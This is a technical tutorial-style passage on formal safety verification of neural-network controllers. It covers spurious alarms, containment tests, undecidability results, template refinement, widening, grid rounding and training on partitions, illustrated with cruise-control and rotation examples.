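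In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) show how fast a verifier's error bounds can grow. They ran the verifier Polar on a system with two state variables, both starting between 0.7 and 0.9. Polar encloses the network's output in a Taylor model, whose error interval grew from $[-0.98, 0.98]$ at the third step to $[-4.47, 4.47]$ at the fourth. In 1,000 simulated runs, the states stayed in much smaller boxes than the ones Polar computed. They attribute most of the excess to the approximation of the network rather than the physics.

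Some spurious alarms remain even if the verifier calculates every successor exactly. In an example from *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, $x$ starts between $-1$ and 1 and never changes, while $y$ starts at 0 and grows at a rate of $x^2$. After one unit of time, the true states form the curve $y = x^2$. A convex set that contains both ends of the curve must also contain the point $(0, 1)$ halfway between them. Every true state differs from that point by at least 0.618 in $x$ or in $y$. If the bad set is a small region around $(0, 1)$, any enclosure made of one convex set raises a spurious alarm. A union of boxes can follow the curve, but the number of boxes grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks. The method in that paper used 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3, 2,389 for 0.1 and 46,421 for 0.02.

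### Is the alarm real?

A single trajectory that reaches $B$ shows that the alarm is real and the system is unsafe. To look for one, the verifier can simulate runs from $X_0$, or use an optimiser to choose the starting state and disturbances that bring the system closest to $B$.

A search that finds no violation doesn't settle whether a system is safe because, as *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous* (2014) points out, there are uncountably many possible disturbances. For example, the scalar system $x' = 0.5x + c$ starts at 0, has disturbances $c$ of up to 0.1 in either direction, and has the bad set $\{x \ge 0.195\}$. It is unsafe, since six disturbances of +0.1 in a row take the state to 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875, 0.19375 and 0.196875. But if a simulator draws each disturbance uniformly at random, the chance of being in the bad set at any given step is at most about one in 90 million,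 and 1,000 runs of 100 steps each have at most about one chance in 900 of finding the violation. An optimiser would find it at once here, but can get stuck when there is a neural network in the loop.

For a ReLU network with linear physics, an MILP can determine whether a true state reaches $B$ at one particular step. The MILP contains a separate copy of the network for each step before the alarm, so a network with 128 neurons and an alarm at step 100 requires 12,800 binary variables. If the solver proves there is no solution, the alarm at that step is spurious.

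A system can be unsafe even when an alarm about it is spurious. Under the crude cruise-control rule from the first section, which brakes at 28 m/s or more and accelerates otherwise, no car crashes before about step 2,000. An alarm at step 500 would therefore be spurious, even though some cars crash later.

A verifier also can't just delete the overlap and keep using the containment test. In the rotation example, it could remove the part of $X_3$ where $|x_1| \ge 2.5$, since no true state is there at step 3. The rest of $X_3$ would still contain every state reachable at step 3, but it would no longer contain the successors of every state in $X_2$. The proof behind the containment test relies on having all of those successors, including those of false states. To use the test again, the verifier has to remove the earlier false states that led to the overlap.

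If the result at step $k$ is inconclusive, the system is still proven safe for the first $k - 1$ steps, which is two steps in the rotation example.

### Drift

In Bacci and colleagues' full cruise-control model, the state includes each car's position on the road. The lead car starts somewhere between 40 and 50 m and moves 2.8 m at every step, so after $t$ steps its position can be anything between

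$$40 + 2.8t \quad \text{and} \quad 50 + 2.8t.$$

The cars keep moving down the road, so at every step the newest reach set contains positions that no earlier set reaches, and the containment test never passes. This happens even when the reach sets are exact, so over-approximation is not the cause. The test fails even though safety depends only on the distance between the cars.

A variable that matters to safety can also drift in a harmless direction. If the controller always brakes, the speed in the small model falls by 0.1 m/s at every step without limit, because nothing in the equations stops the car at zero. A verifier that keeps a lower limit on the speed will compute new sets forever. The states with a positive gap and a speed of at most 28 m/s form a safe invariant if the car starts among them, but that invariant extends infinitely far in two directions. Finitely many bounded sets cannot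 cover an unbounded reach set, so the template must leave some directions unbounded.

### Convergence without arrival

The procedure can also run for ever when the reach set is bounded. Take the scalar system again, now with the starting interval $[1, 2]$ and the bad set $\{x \ge 3\}$. With an exact post operator, the abstract reach sets are

$$X_t = [-0.2 + 1.2 \cdot 0.5^t,\;\; 0.2 + 1.8 \cdot 0.5^t].$$

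The lower end gets closer to $-0.2$ at every step without reaching it, so each new interval contains a sliver of states below every earlier interval. That sliver is about 0.0012 wide at step 10 and about a millionth wide at step 20, but it never disappears. The containment test therefore never passes, even though no state ever gets above 2.

The same system gets a proof in one step from the larger starting interval $[-1, 2]$. That interval contains $[1, 2]$, so its proof covers every trajectory of the smaller problem. Entering more precise knowledge of where the system starts can therefore lose the proof. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) describes similar surprises in program verification, where more precise information about a program's starting values can stop a verifier from proving something it could prove before.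 It also notes that simple iteration may never finish if the sets can keep growing forever, as intervals can.

In practice, outward rounding ends the sequence with a valid proof after a few dozen steps, but the number of steps depends on how fast the system converges. If the factor 0.5 were 0.999, with the same disturbances and a bad set far enough away, the lower end would approach $-100$ and take roughly 30,000 steps to settle in double precision. That many steps is easy to compute for a scalar formula, but a neural network would require solving several MILPs for every piece at each step.

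### Rectangles and octagons in cruise control

Bacci and colleagues show both failures on a single cruise-control network, which they trained to keep a distance of 10 m. The cars started 20 to 40 m apart.

The rectangles reached a distance of zero because they limit the two cars' positions separately and ignore how they are related. Suppose that in every case the network has brought the following car to exactly 10 m behind the lead car, and the lead car is somewhere between 500 and 510 m. The following car is then between 490 and 500 m. The rectangle allows any combination of positions from the two ranges, including both cars at 500 m, which counts as a crash even though the true distance is always 10 m.

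Octagons also limit the difference between the two cars' positions, so they captured the distance between the cars and avoided the bad set. But they limited each car's position too, and because the cars were moving, this produced an endless sequence of sets further and further along the road.

The rectangles hit the bad set first, but they would never have passed the containment test either, because they also limit the positions. A third template that ignored absolute position avoided both problems and gave a proof, which confirms that the rectangles' overlap with the bad set was a false alarm.

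Bacci and colleagues report the same pattern for a larger group of cruise-control networks, each with a verification time limit of 300 s. Rectangles and octagons led to either false alarms or time-outs. A time-out doesn't show whether the test would have passed at the next step or never.

The octagons enclosed the true states more tightly than the rectangles, and as a result the analysis ran without end instead of failing quickly. In the scalar example, a looser set makes a failing proof succeed. If post returns $[-0.3, 1.1]$ for $X_1$ instead of the exact $[0.4, 1.1]$, the successors of this interval are $[-0.25, 0.65]$, which lies inside $X_0 \cup X_1 = [-0.3, 2]$, so the test passes at $k = 2$. *Widening* enlarges sets deliberately to get this effect. To be useful, an abstraction needs to be tight only in the directions that lead to $B$.

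### A limit that no method escapes

Better templates can fix all the examples so far, but no verifier can prove every safe system safe. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that safety is *undecidable* for neural-network controllers, meaning no program can answer every instance correctly in finite time.

The proof uses *two-counter machines*, simple computers with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter unless it is 0, jump to another instruction if a counter is 0, or stop the machine. These machines are slow, but they can simulate any computer program. It has long been known that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop.

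The current line $p$ and the counters $c_0$ and $c_1$ completely describe the machine at any moment. Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network that takes these three numbers and outputs their values after the next instruction. The physics only sets the next state to the network's output. The system starts at $(0, 0, 0)$, and the bad set contains all states in which $p$ is the number of the stop line. The system is unsafe exactly when the machine stops, so a program that could always decide safety could also decide whether any given machine stops.

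A machine with three lines shows how a network can do this:

- Line 0: add 1 to $c_0$.
- Line 1: if $c_1$ is 0, jump to line 0.
- Line 2: stop.

The network first has to detect the current line. The formula

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(p - \ell) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\ell - p)\big)$$

gives 1 if $p = \ell$ and 0 for every other whole number $p$. The value $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - c_1)$ is 1 only if the machine is at line 1 and $c_1$ is 0, which is when it has to jump. The next state is then

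$$p' = p + a_0 + a_1 - 2z, \qquad c_0' = c_0 + a_0, \qquad c_1' = c_1.$$

The system goes from $(0, 0, 0)$ to $(1, 1, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$, $(1, 2, 0)$ and so on. It never reaches line 2, so it is safe, but it drifts because $c_0$ grows forever. Here a person can easily see that $c_1$ stays at 0 and the machine always jumps back, but no method can find such a reason for every safe machine.

Schilling and Zimmermann's networks have a separate block for every instruction. All blocks run in parallel, but only the block for the current instruction changes anything. Three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers are enough for every machine, though the layers get wider as the list of instructions gets longer. The weights are whole numbers, there is a single starting state, and there are no disturbances. Earlier work had shown that complicated physics makes the question undecidable even without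 a controller, but here the physics is trivial, so the undecidability comes from the network alone.

Bacci and colleagues' controllers choose from a fixed list of actions instead of outputting the next state, but this doesn't affect the argument. Each instruction has at most two possible outcomes, and each outcome adds fixed amounts to $p$, $c_0$ and $c_1$. We can make each outcome an action and have the network score the correct one highest. The physics then only adds the corresponding amounts.

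Restricting the state to a bounded region doesn't help either, as long as the arithmetic is exact. A system can store a counter $c$ as the number $u = 2^{-c}$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the counter halves $u$, subtracting 1 doubles it, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2u - 1)$ is 1 if the counter is 0 and 0 otherwise. This encoding would fail if every step added a disturbance of fixed size, because the values of $u$ for large counts differ by tiny amounts. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a system that runs on one has finitely many states, and a program could in principle check them all. But three 64-bit numbers have about $6 \times 10^{57}$ combinations, so checking them all is impractical.

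### Why proofs of safety have to be incomplete

The undecidability result concerns programs that must answer both "safe" and "unsafe", but it also rules out a verifier that only confirms safety, if it must confirm every safe system and no unsafe ones. A program can already find every violation by working through the steps in order, so running it alongside such a verifier would give both answers.

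With a single starting state and no disturbances, the program searches for a failure by running the system and stopping if it enters $B$. Schilling and Zimmermann show that the search still works for a polyhedron of starting states if the physics switches between finitely many linear rules. For each number of steps $k$, the program can check exactly whether some starting state leads to $B$ after $k$ steps. The search eventually finds such a $k$ if the system is unsafe, but it runs forever if the system is safe.

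Suppose a verifier never wrongly reports "safe" and always halts with "safe" on a safe system. We could run it alongside the search for violations. The verifier would confirm every safe system and the search would find a violation in every unsafe one, so together they would answer every safety question. Schilling and Zimmermann's theorem rules this out. Every sound verifier for these systems therefore fails to confirm some safe systems, whatever templates or post operator it uses and however long it runs.

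The same argument shows that some safe systems have no safe invariant made of finitely many polyhedra with rational coefficients. A program could list all such sets and check each in turn, because with a ReLU network and linear physics the three conditions for a safe invariant involve only linear inequalities. If every safe system had such an invariant, the program would eventually find it and confirm that the system is safe.

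The theorem shows that some safe systems must fail to get a proof, but its hard cases are networks designed to imitate a computer. A given trained controller may still have a safety proof.

### When no polyhedral invariant exists

A rotating system can be safe and still have no polyhedral invariant. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that starts at $(1, 0)$ and rotates by $\arctan 2$, about 63.4 degrees, at every step. This angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so the state never returns to an earlier position and eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point on the unit circle.

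The circle is an invariant, but no finite union of closed polyhedra is, except the whole plane. A closed invariant must contain every point that the state approaches, so it must look the same after a turn by any angle, and a set with straight edges can't. If the containment test passed, it would produce such a union, so it can never give a proof for this system, however many directions the template has. But if a little damping also moved the state 1% closer to the origin with every turn, a regular polygon with 23 sides would be an invariant.

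The *Monniaux problem*, named after the computer scientist David Monniaux, is to decide whether a system has a safe invariant of a given kind. Whether this is decidable depends on which sets and systems we allow. Monniaux (2017), in *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems*, proved that the problem is undecidable for convex polyhedra, but the proof required the system to test a quadratic condition. Monniaux (2026), in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems*, removed that requirement.

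| Result | Allowed invariants | Systems | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monniaux, 2017 | Convex polyhedra with a limited number of sides | Linear updates, polynomial conditions, real variables | Yes |
| Monniaux, 2017 | All convex polyhedra | Linear updates, polynomial conditions | No |
| Fijalkow and colleagues, 2019 | Finite unions of polyhedra | Two linear rules, either of which may apply at any step | No |
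| Fijalkow and colleagues, 2019 | Finite unions of closed polyhedra | One linear rule, one starting point and one bad point | Yes |
| Monniaux, 2026 | All convex polyhedra, one per program line | Linear updates and conditions, six variables | No |

The systems in the 2026 proof are always safe, but polyhedra cannot always prove it. Monniaux again starts from a two-counter machine and adds a clock $t$ and a number $y = t(t+1)/2$, which takes the values 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. The points $(t, y)$ lie on a parabola, and the system can enter the bad set only from a point below the parabola, which it never reaches. If the machine stops, there are finitely many points, and bounded polyhedra can enclose them without extending below the parabola. If the machine runs forever, some polyhedron has to contain infinitely many of these points, so it must contain an endless straight line along which $t$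 keeps increasing. Any such line eventually falls below the parabola. For example, a line that starts at $(4, 10)$ and climbs by 100 at every step is below it after 192 steps. A polyhedral invariant that proves safety therefore exists exactly when the machine stops.

The 2017 proof used its quadratic condition to detect points below the parabola. In the new proof, the system copies the point and moves the copy back along the curve one step at a time until its clock reaches zero, which takes only additions and subtractions. If the copy then has a negative $y$, the original point was below the curve. The question is still open for two to five variables. An algorithm exists for one variable, where the polyhedra are intervals.

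The 2026 result doesn't apply directly to the containment test, because the theorem allows only one polyhedron per program line and the test can use many. But it does show that the search for a proof can be undecidable even when the system is known to be safe.

If the template is fixed and the invariant may have only one piece, the search becomes decidable for linear updates and conditions. In the scalar example with starting interval $[1, 2]$, an interval $[l, u]$ is a safe invariant if it satisfies

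$$l \le 1, \qquad u \ge 2, \qquad l \le 0.5l - 0.1, \qquad u \ge 0.5u + 0.1, \qquad u < 3.$$

The solutions are all intervals with $l \le -0.2$ and $2 \le u < 3$. Monniaux warns that general algorithms for solving such conditions don't scale to large systems. But in this example, a few lines of algebra give a proof that the step-by-step procedure would never reach with exact sets.

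## What helps the procedure terminate?

The proof behind the containment test requires only that each abstract reach set contain every true successor of the previous one. A verifier can therefore choose the shape of its sets freely and make them larger than necessary. This can end a run that would otherwise never terminate, but the larger sets may overlap the bad set.

### Leaving directions out

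If a variable drifts and doesn't matter for safety, the template can leave it unbounded. For cruise control, Bacci and colleagues designed a template that bounds four quantities from above and below: the distance between the cars, the difference between their speeds, the lead car's speed and the following car's acceleration. It has no direction for either car's position on the road.

Leaving the positions out costs no precision because nothing else depends on them. If $d$ is the distance, $r$ the lead car's speed minus the following car's, and $a$ the following car's stored acceleration, then

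$$d' = d + 0.1\,r, \qquad r' = r - 0.1\,a.$$

The network computes the next acceleration from $d$ and the following car's speed, which is the lead car's speed minus $r$. So the template bounds everything that determines their next values. If it bounded only $d$, the verifier would have to allow any value of $r$. The distance could then be zero after a single step, and the procedure would stop with a spurious alarm at $k = 1$.

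The cart-pole template bounds the pole's angle and angular velocity with an octagon and ignores the cart's position and velocity. Bacci and colleagues do not limit the cart's position, so it could drift. In their model, the pole's next state depends only on its angle, its angular velocity and the action. But the network also takes the cart's position and velocity as input, so a sound verifier would have to follow every action the network might output for any values of those two.

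Dropping a direction is always sound because it only enlarges the set. The choice of directions depends mainly on the physics and the bad set, so Bacci and colleagues could use one template per system to verify several networks.

### Adding directions

The rotation example needed more directions, not fewer. Boxes grew until they hit the bad set, but with octagons $X_2$ was equal to $X_0$. For a linear step $x' = Ax$, the support function explains why:

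$$\rho_{AX}(\delta) = \rho_X(A^{\mathsf T}\delta).$$

The new limit in direction $\delta$ is the old limit in direction $A^{\mathsf T}\delta$, which is $\delta$ carried one step back. If the template also contains that direction, up to a positive factor, the verifier can read off the new limit exactly. In the 45-degree example, the direction $x_1$ becomes $x_1 - x_2$ one step back, then $-x_2$, then $-x_1 - x_2$, and so on through the eight directions of the octagon, returning to $x_1$ after eight steps.

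A turn of 30 degrees would need 12 directions, and a turn of one degree would need 360. In the small cruise-control model, an exact limit on the gap $h$ requires a limit on $h - 0.1v$, which requires one on $h - 0.2v$, and so on without end. The user has to stop adding limits at some point and accept some false states.

Every extra direction takes more computation and adds a limit that has to stop moving before the containment test can pass. Adding a direction that removes a false alarm can therefore make the procedure run forever.

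### Letting a spurious alarm choose the directions

A verifier can find useful directions by working backwards from a spurious alarm. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues described the general approach for computer programs in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. The verifier starts with a coarse model, analyses each spurious alarm and refines the model enough to remove it. In 2017, Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues applied this approach to templates in *Counterexample-guided Refinement of Template Polyhedra*.

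After an alarm at step $k$, their method looks for a sequence of half-spaces, sets that consist of everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the notation used here, they must satisfy

$$X_0 \subseteq H_0, \qquad F(H_i) \subseteq H_{i+1}, \qquad H_k \cap B = \emptyset.$$

If such a sequence exists, the alarm is spurious, because the true state at step $i$ always lies in $H_i$. The verifier then adds the outward direction of each half-space to the template and restarts from $X_0$. Since the template now contains the direction of $H_0$, the new enclosure of $X_0$ lies inside $H_0$. The true successors of that enclosure lie in $H_1$, so their tightest enclosure does too. The same holds at every step up to $k$, so the alarm can't recur.

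In the rotation example, the box at step 3 includes states with $x_1 \ge 2.5$. These half-spaces show that this part of the alarm is spurious:

| Step | Half-space |
|---|---|
| 0 | $-x_1 - x_2 \le 2$ |
| 1 | $-x_2 \le \sqrt 2$ |
| 2 | $x_1 - x_2 \le 2$ |
| 3 | $x_1 \le \sqrt 2$ |

The box template lacks the directions $-x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, so the verifier adds them. It also adds the two opposite directions from the overlap on the other side, where $x_1 \le -2.5$. These additions make the template an octagon, a shape that was not specified in advance.

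Bogomolov and colleagues tested their method on systems that switch between modes, where each mode limits the rates of change to a fixed convex set. On a safe model of five cars with simple cruise control, their tool started from an empty template and removed 64 spurious alarms by adding 64 directions, which took about a second. When it started from octagons, it had 1,600 directions and timed out after 24 hours. On a protocol that synchronises the clocks of 17 components, the tool needed 578 directions and four minutes when it started from an empty template. With octagons, it had 27,774 directions and timed out.

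The octagons never produced a false alarm in these timed-out runs. Bogomolov and colleagues attribute the time-outs to the number of directions, which led to larger and larger regions. They observe that small templates helped the analysis converge.

Bogomolov and colleagues prove that suitable half-spaces exist for every spurious alarm in their class of systems, apart from some degenerate cases. The proof relies on convexity, so they leave even systems with linear differential equations to later work. A neural network usually destroys convexity, and adding directions to the template can't remove false states from gaps inside a set. Bacci and colleagues mention automatic refinement only as a possible extension of their method. Refinement may also never terminate, because each new template could remove one spurious alarm and introduce another.

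### Rounding outward to a grid

Better directions don't help the scalar system $x' = 0.5x + c$ with disturbances of up to 0.1 and the starting interval $[1, 2]$. An interval describes each of its reach sets exactly, but the lower end approaches $-0.2$ for ever. Rounding each interval outward to multiples of 0.1 solves this:

| $k$ | Successors of the previous interval | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
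| 1 | $[0.4, 1.1]$ | $[0.4, 1.1]$ |
| 2 | $[0.1, 0.65]$ | $[0.1, 0.7]$ |
| 3 | $[-0.05, 0.45]$ | $[-0.1, 0.5]$ |
| 4 | $[-0.15, 0.35]$ | $[-0.2, 0.4]$ |
| 5 | $[-0.2, 0.3]$ | $[-0.2, 0.3]$ |

The last interval lies inside the one before it, so the containment test passes at $k = 5$ with the invariant $[-0.2, 2]$. Outward rounding in floating-point arithmetic works the same way but takes dozens of steps because its grid is so fine.

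With a grid, the procedure must stop if the sets stay in a bounded region. Suppose the region has $N$ cells and every abstract reach set is a union of whole cells. If the containment test fails at step $k$, then $X_k$ contains a state outside all earlier sets. $X_k$ therefore contains a whole cell that includes this state, and no earlier set contains that cell. Each failed test covers at least one new cell, so at most $N$ tests can fail.

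In the scalar example, the region from $-1$ to 3 has 40 cells, and $X_0$ covers ten of them, so the test can fail at most 30 times. It fails four times. To guarantee termination in general, the verifier can return an inconclusive result if a set leaves the region. But the bound on the number of steps is rarely useful, since six variables with 100 intervals each make $10^{12}$ cells.

A coarser grid can save many steps. With a factor of 0.999 instead of 0.5, the lower end approaches $-100$ and takes roughly 30,000 steps to settle in double precision. On a grid of whole numbers, the lower end moves down by 1 at every step, and the test passes at step 102, provided the bad set is far enough away.

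The extra states from rounding can build up if the system doesn't pull its states together. If the verifier rounds all eight limits of the octagon in the rotation example up to multiples of 0.1, the limit on $x_1$ behaves as follows:

| Step | Exact limit | Limit on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 21 | 1.41 | 2.5 |

At step 21 the octagon touches the bad set, so the procedure raises a false alarm instead of finding the two-step proof. Even double-precision rounding makes $X_2$ slightly larger than $X_0$, so that proof holds only in exact arithmetic. But if each turn also moved the state 1% closer to the origin, the test would pass at $k = 2$ on a grid of 0.001. The grid has to be fine enough that the contraction shrinks the set more than rounding enlarges it.

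### Widening

Widening sets a bound to infinity if it keeps moving. Since a program has finitely many variables, this can happen only finitely many times. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced widening in 1977 to analyze programs, because their method ran forever on some loops. Cousot (2024) recalls that they tried several other ideas with moderate success before choosing this one.

The verifier keeps a single set $Z_n$ that contains everything found so far:

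$$Z_0 = X_0, \qquad Z_{n+1} = Z_n \,\nabla\, \mathrm{post}(Z_n).$$

The *widening operator* $\nabla$ must return a set that contains both of its inputs, and every sequence built by applying it repeatedly must stop changing after finitely many steps. For a template, the verifier can keep each limit that the new set satisfies and move any other limit to the next value on a fixed list of *thresholds* that is far enough out, or to infinity if there is none. With $m$ directions and $T$ thresholds for each, the limits can move at most $m(T+1)$ times in total, which is 32 times for eight directions and three thresholds.

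The verifier stops when $\mathrm{post}(Z_n)$ lies inside $Z_n$. Then $Z_n$ is an invariant, and if it avoids the bad set, the system is safe.

Suppose the earlier scalar system has the bad set $B = \{x \ge 3\}$ and widening uses a threshold at $-1$. The successors of $[1, 2]$ are $[0.4, 1.1]$, which stay below the upper limit but extend past the lower one. Widening moves the lower limit to $-1$, which gives $Z_1 = [-1, 2]$. Its successors, $[-0.6, 1.1]$, lie inside it, so two applications of post give a proof. Without a threshold, the lower limit would become $-\infty$, which would also prove safety because the bad set lies above the upper limit.

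Now let the bad set be $\{x \le -0.5\}$. The system is still safe, since true states never fall below $-0.2$. But $[-1, 2]$ overlaps this bad set, so a verifier that checks every widened set stops with an inconclusive result. The grid still succeeds, with the invariant $[-0.2, 2]$. Widening would also have worked with a threshold at $-0.45$, because the successors of $[-0.45, 2]$ lie in $[-0.325, 1.1]$. A threshold just short of the bad set is therefore a sensible choice.

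Waiting before widening can also help. A limit might move for ten steps while the controller corrects its starting position and then stop, and widening at the first step would discard a limit that was about to settle. To avoid this, the verifier can *unroll* the first few steps, storing their sets separately and combining sets only after that.

Combining sets into one convex set has its own drawback, because it fills in the space between them. Müller and colleagues show this with a small network whose solver updates two numbers until they settle. Even with the first two steps unrolled, the combined set was too large to prove that the network classifies the inputs correctly.

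### Narrowing

Once widening has found an invariant $Z$, *narrowing* can shrink it. Every state on a trajectory is either an initial state or a successor of an earlier one, so the verifier can replace $Z$ with

$$Z' = Z \cap \big(X_0 \cup \mathrm{post}(Z)\big).$$

The set $Z'$ is still an invariant. It is contained in $Z$, so the successors of its states lie in both $Z$ and $\mathrm{post}(Z)$, and therefore in $Z'$.

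In the scalar example, narrowing shrinks $[-1, 2]$ to $[-0.6, 2]$ and then to $[-0.4, 2]$, which avoids the bad set $\{x \le -0.5\}$. A verifier that narrows before checking for overlap with the bad set therefore recovers the proof. Further rounds move the lower bound to $-0.3$, $-0.25$ and on towards $-0.2$. This sequence doesn't end either, but the verifier can stop after any round because every set in the sequence is an invariant.

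If widening has pushed the lower limit to $-\infty$, narrowing can't make it finite again. The successors of $(-\infty, 2]$ are $(-\infty, 1.1]$, so the lower limit stays infinite. Finite thresholds therefore help even when widening terminates without them.

### Changing the initial set

A larger initial set can allow a proof where a smaller one does not, as in the scalar system. But some of the added states may actually be unsafe. In cruise control, including a gap of 1 m at 36 m/s would make the proof fail for every other state in the set.

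A safer choice is to add only the states where the system ends up. In simulation, runs of the scalar system settle in or near $[-0.2, 0.2]$, so we could add the interval $[-0.3, 0.3]$. The successors of this interval lie in $[-0.25, 0.25]$, which is inside it. The successors of $[1, 2]$ are $[0.4, 1.1]$, then $[0.1, 0.65]$, then $[-0.05, 0.425]$. Together, $[-0.3, 0.3]$ and $[0.1, 0.65]$ cover $[-0.05, 0.425]$, so the containment test passes at $k = 3$. We use the simulations only to choose which states to add, so a poor choice can waste time but can't make the proof wrong.

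Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces usually gives tighter bounds, which can remove spurious alarms. It also lets different processors work on the pieces at the same time. Tian and colleagues split the initial set for both reasons. But the number of pieces grows quickly, since halving the range of each of six variables already produces 64.

Splitting can also lose a proof if each piece is run separately. Suppose we cut $[-1, 2]$ at 0.5. The successors of $[-1, 0.5]$ lie in $[-0.6, 0.35]$, so that piece is proved in one step. The lower end of the other piece, $[0.5, 2]$, keeps falling towards $-0.2$, so its containment test never passes. In a joint run, the test passes at once because the pieces cover each other's successors. Separate runs can also share results, so once one run finds a safe invariant, the others can drop any piece that lies inside it.

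The verifier can split later sets in the same way. Cutting a piece where the network switches actions removes many false states, because the network then takes the same action throughout each part. In his work on random controllers, Bacci chooses a template direction that follows the boundary between a network's preferred actions, so that the verifier needs fewer pieces.

### Merging pieces

With repeated splitting, a run can time out because there are too many pieces, even though their bounds have almost stopped changing. Dropping pieces that earlier ones cover reduces the number without adding false states. Merging neighbouring pieces into one enclosing piece reduces it further but usually adds some false states.

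Tian and colleagues merge two boxes if one contains the other, or if they overlap or nearly touch along one axis and have almost the same limits along all the others. "Almost" means within a preset distance. In one of their examples the distance is 0.02, and the boxes are

$$[0.08, 0.16] \times [0.30, 0.40] \quad\text{and}\quad [0.17, 0.25] \times [0.32, 0.42].$$

They merge into $[0.08, 0.25] \times [0.30, 0.42]$, which has about 28% more area than the two boxes together.

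Their algorithm also follows chains of neighbours and encloses each chain in one box, which can add far more area. For example, 50 squares with sides of 0.1 might each sit 0.1 further right and 0.02 higher than the last. Every neighbouring pair meets the condition, so the algorithm merges all 50 into a box of 5 by 1.08, almost 11 times the total area of the squares. A limit on the size of merged boxes would prevent this.

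Merging pieces is sound if the verifier does it before computing successors, because each original piece then lies inside a merged one. Merging old pieces afterwards to help the containment test can be unsound, because the box around two separate pieces contains states between them whose successors the verifier has never computed. The verifier must first apply post to the merged piece, unless it contains no new states.

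### Changing the time step

Bacci and colleagues verified their cart-pole controllers with two control periods, 0.02 s and 0.001 s. The control period sets how often the controller acts, so each period creates a different closed loop and needs its own proof.

The verifier can also compare states several steps apart, which requires no change to the controller. In the rotation example, two turns of 45 degrees make 90 degrees, which maps the square $X_0$ onto itself. If the verifier computes both turns together and encloses only the result in a box, the new box equals $X_0$ and the test passes immediately. The verifier must also check the states after the first turn, which lie in a box of half-width 1.41 and therefore avoid the bad set at 2.5.

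This gives a proof with plain boxes, although no finite union of boxes is a safe invariant for the system. The invariant consists of the square and the diamond that follows it. The verifier encloses the diamond in a box only to compare it with the bad set, and never computes successors from that box.

With a neural network, computing two steps together doubles the number of on-off variables in each optimisation problem, so it is most useful for small networks or for closed loops that nearly repeat after a few steps.

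### Training on a finite partition

We can train a network to be easier to bound, instead of computing tighter bounds on its output. Tian and colleagues divide the state space into a grid of boxes and add a layer in front of the network. This layer replaces the exact state with the limits of the box that contains it. With boxes 0.1 wide, for example, the state $(0.35, 0.25)$ becomes $(0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3)$. All states in a box give the network the same input, so it outputs the same action for all of them.

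To compute successors, the verifier BBReach first cuts the current set along the grid lines. It then runs the network once for each part to get a fixed action and computes the motion under that action. It doesn't approximate the network, so the network's size and activation functions don't matter. In one example, the first variable lies between 0.15 and 0.2, the second between 0.2 and 0.3, and the action is 0.5. After 0.1 s the computed box is $[0.172, 0.232] \times [0.25, 0.35]$. The remaining error comes from approximating the physics, enclosing sets in boxes and merging the boxes.

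This removes one cause of spurious alarms, but it requires a new controller. Tian and colleagues trained controllers for seven tasks with two to six state variables and report rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks. The extra layer added 0.8 to 7.6 s to training time. It also makes the controller's action jump at every grid line, which may be undesirable in a real machine.

BBReach works up to a fixed number of steps and doesn't use a containment test. Training on a partition wouldn't guarantee that such a test passes, because the successor boxes can still have infinitely many possible bounds. But if the verifier also rounded each successor outward to whole boxes of the partition, it would have only finitely many boxes to check. It could compute the successors of each box once and store them, so a partition with $N$ boxes would need at most $N$ computations.

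The boxes would have to be small compared with the distance the system moves in one step. Suppose each box covers a 1 m range of the gap between two cars, and the rear car comes 1 cm closer at each step. If the gap starts between 9 and 10 m, the rounded set gains a new box at each step and includes a crash after nine steps, although the actual gap has shrunk by only 9 cm. The training partition could stay coarse if the verifier used a finer grid for rounding.

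### Which to try first

Before changing anything, it's worth searching for a real crash by simulation or optimisation, because no heuristic can prove an unsafe system safe. After that, you can choose what to try based on how the limits move from step to step. The order in this table is inferred from the mechanisms and examples above, not from a systematic comparison.

| What the run looks like | Try first | Then |
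|---|---|---|
| A limit moves by about the same amount at every step | Drop that direction, or use a relative quantity such as distance | Widen the limit |
| A limit moves by less and less | Round outward to a grid | Widen to a threshold just short of the bad set, then narrow; or add the states where simulations settle |
| Limits grow faster and faster until an alarm | Add directions derived from the alarm | Compute several steps together, or split the sets |
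| An alarm comes from states between separate clusters | Split where the network changes its action | Split the initial set |
| Limits hardly move, but the number of pieces keeps growing | Drop covered pieces | Merge close neighbours, with a limit on the size of the result |

Retraining on a partition comes last because it replaces the controller that needed a proof. It is most attractive when the bounds on the network's output cause most of the excess, as Tian and colleagues found in their test of Polar, and when the old controller isn't yet in use.

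## What happened when the test was run on trained controllers?

Bacci and colleagues applied the containment test to 39 trained networks and report proofs for at least 35 of them. They trained the networks with *proximal policy optimisation*, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the controller. Every network had two hidden layers, and they limited verification to 300 s per network on a four-core computer.

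### Three control problems

The simplest problem is a bouncing ball, which starts 7 to 10 m above the ground and loses 10% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 s, the network either does nothing or hits the ball with a piston, which adds 4 m/s to its downward speed. The ball should keep bouncing, but the reward function penalises every use of the piston. Bacci and colleagues trained 11 networks for this problem, with 32 neurons per layer. The networks for the other two problems had 64.

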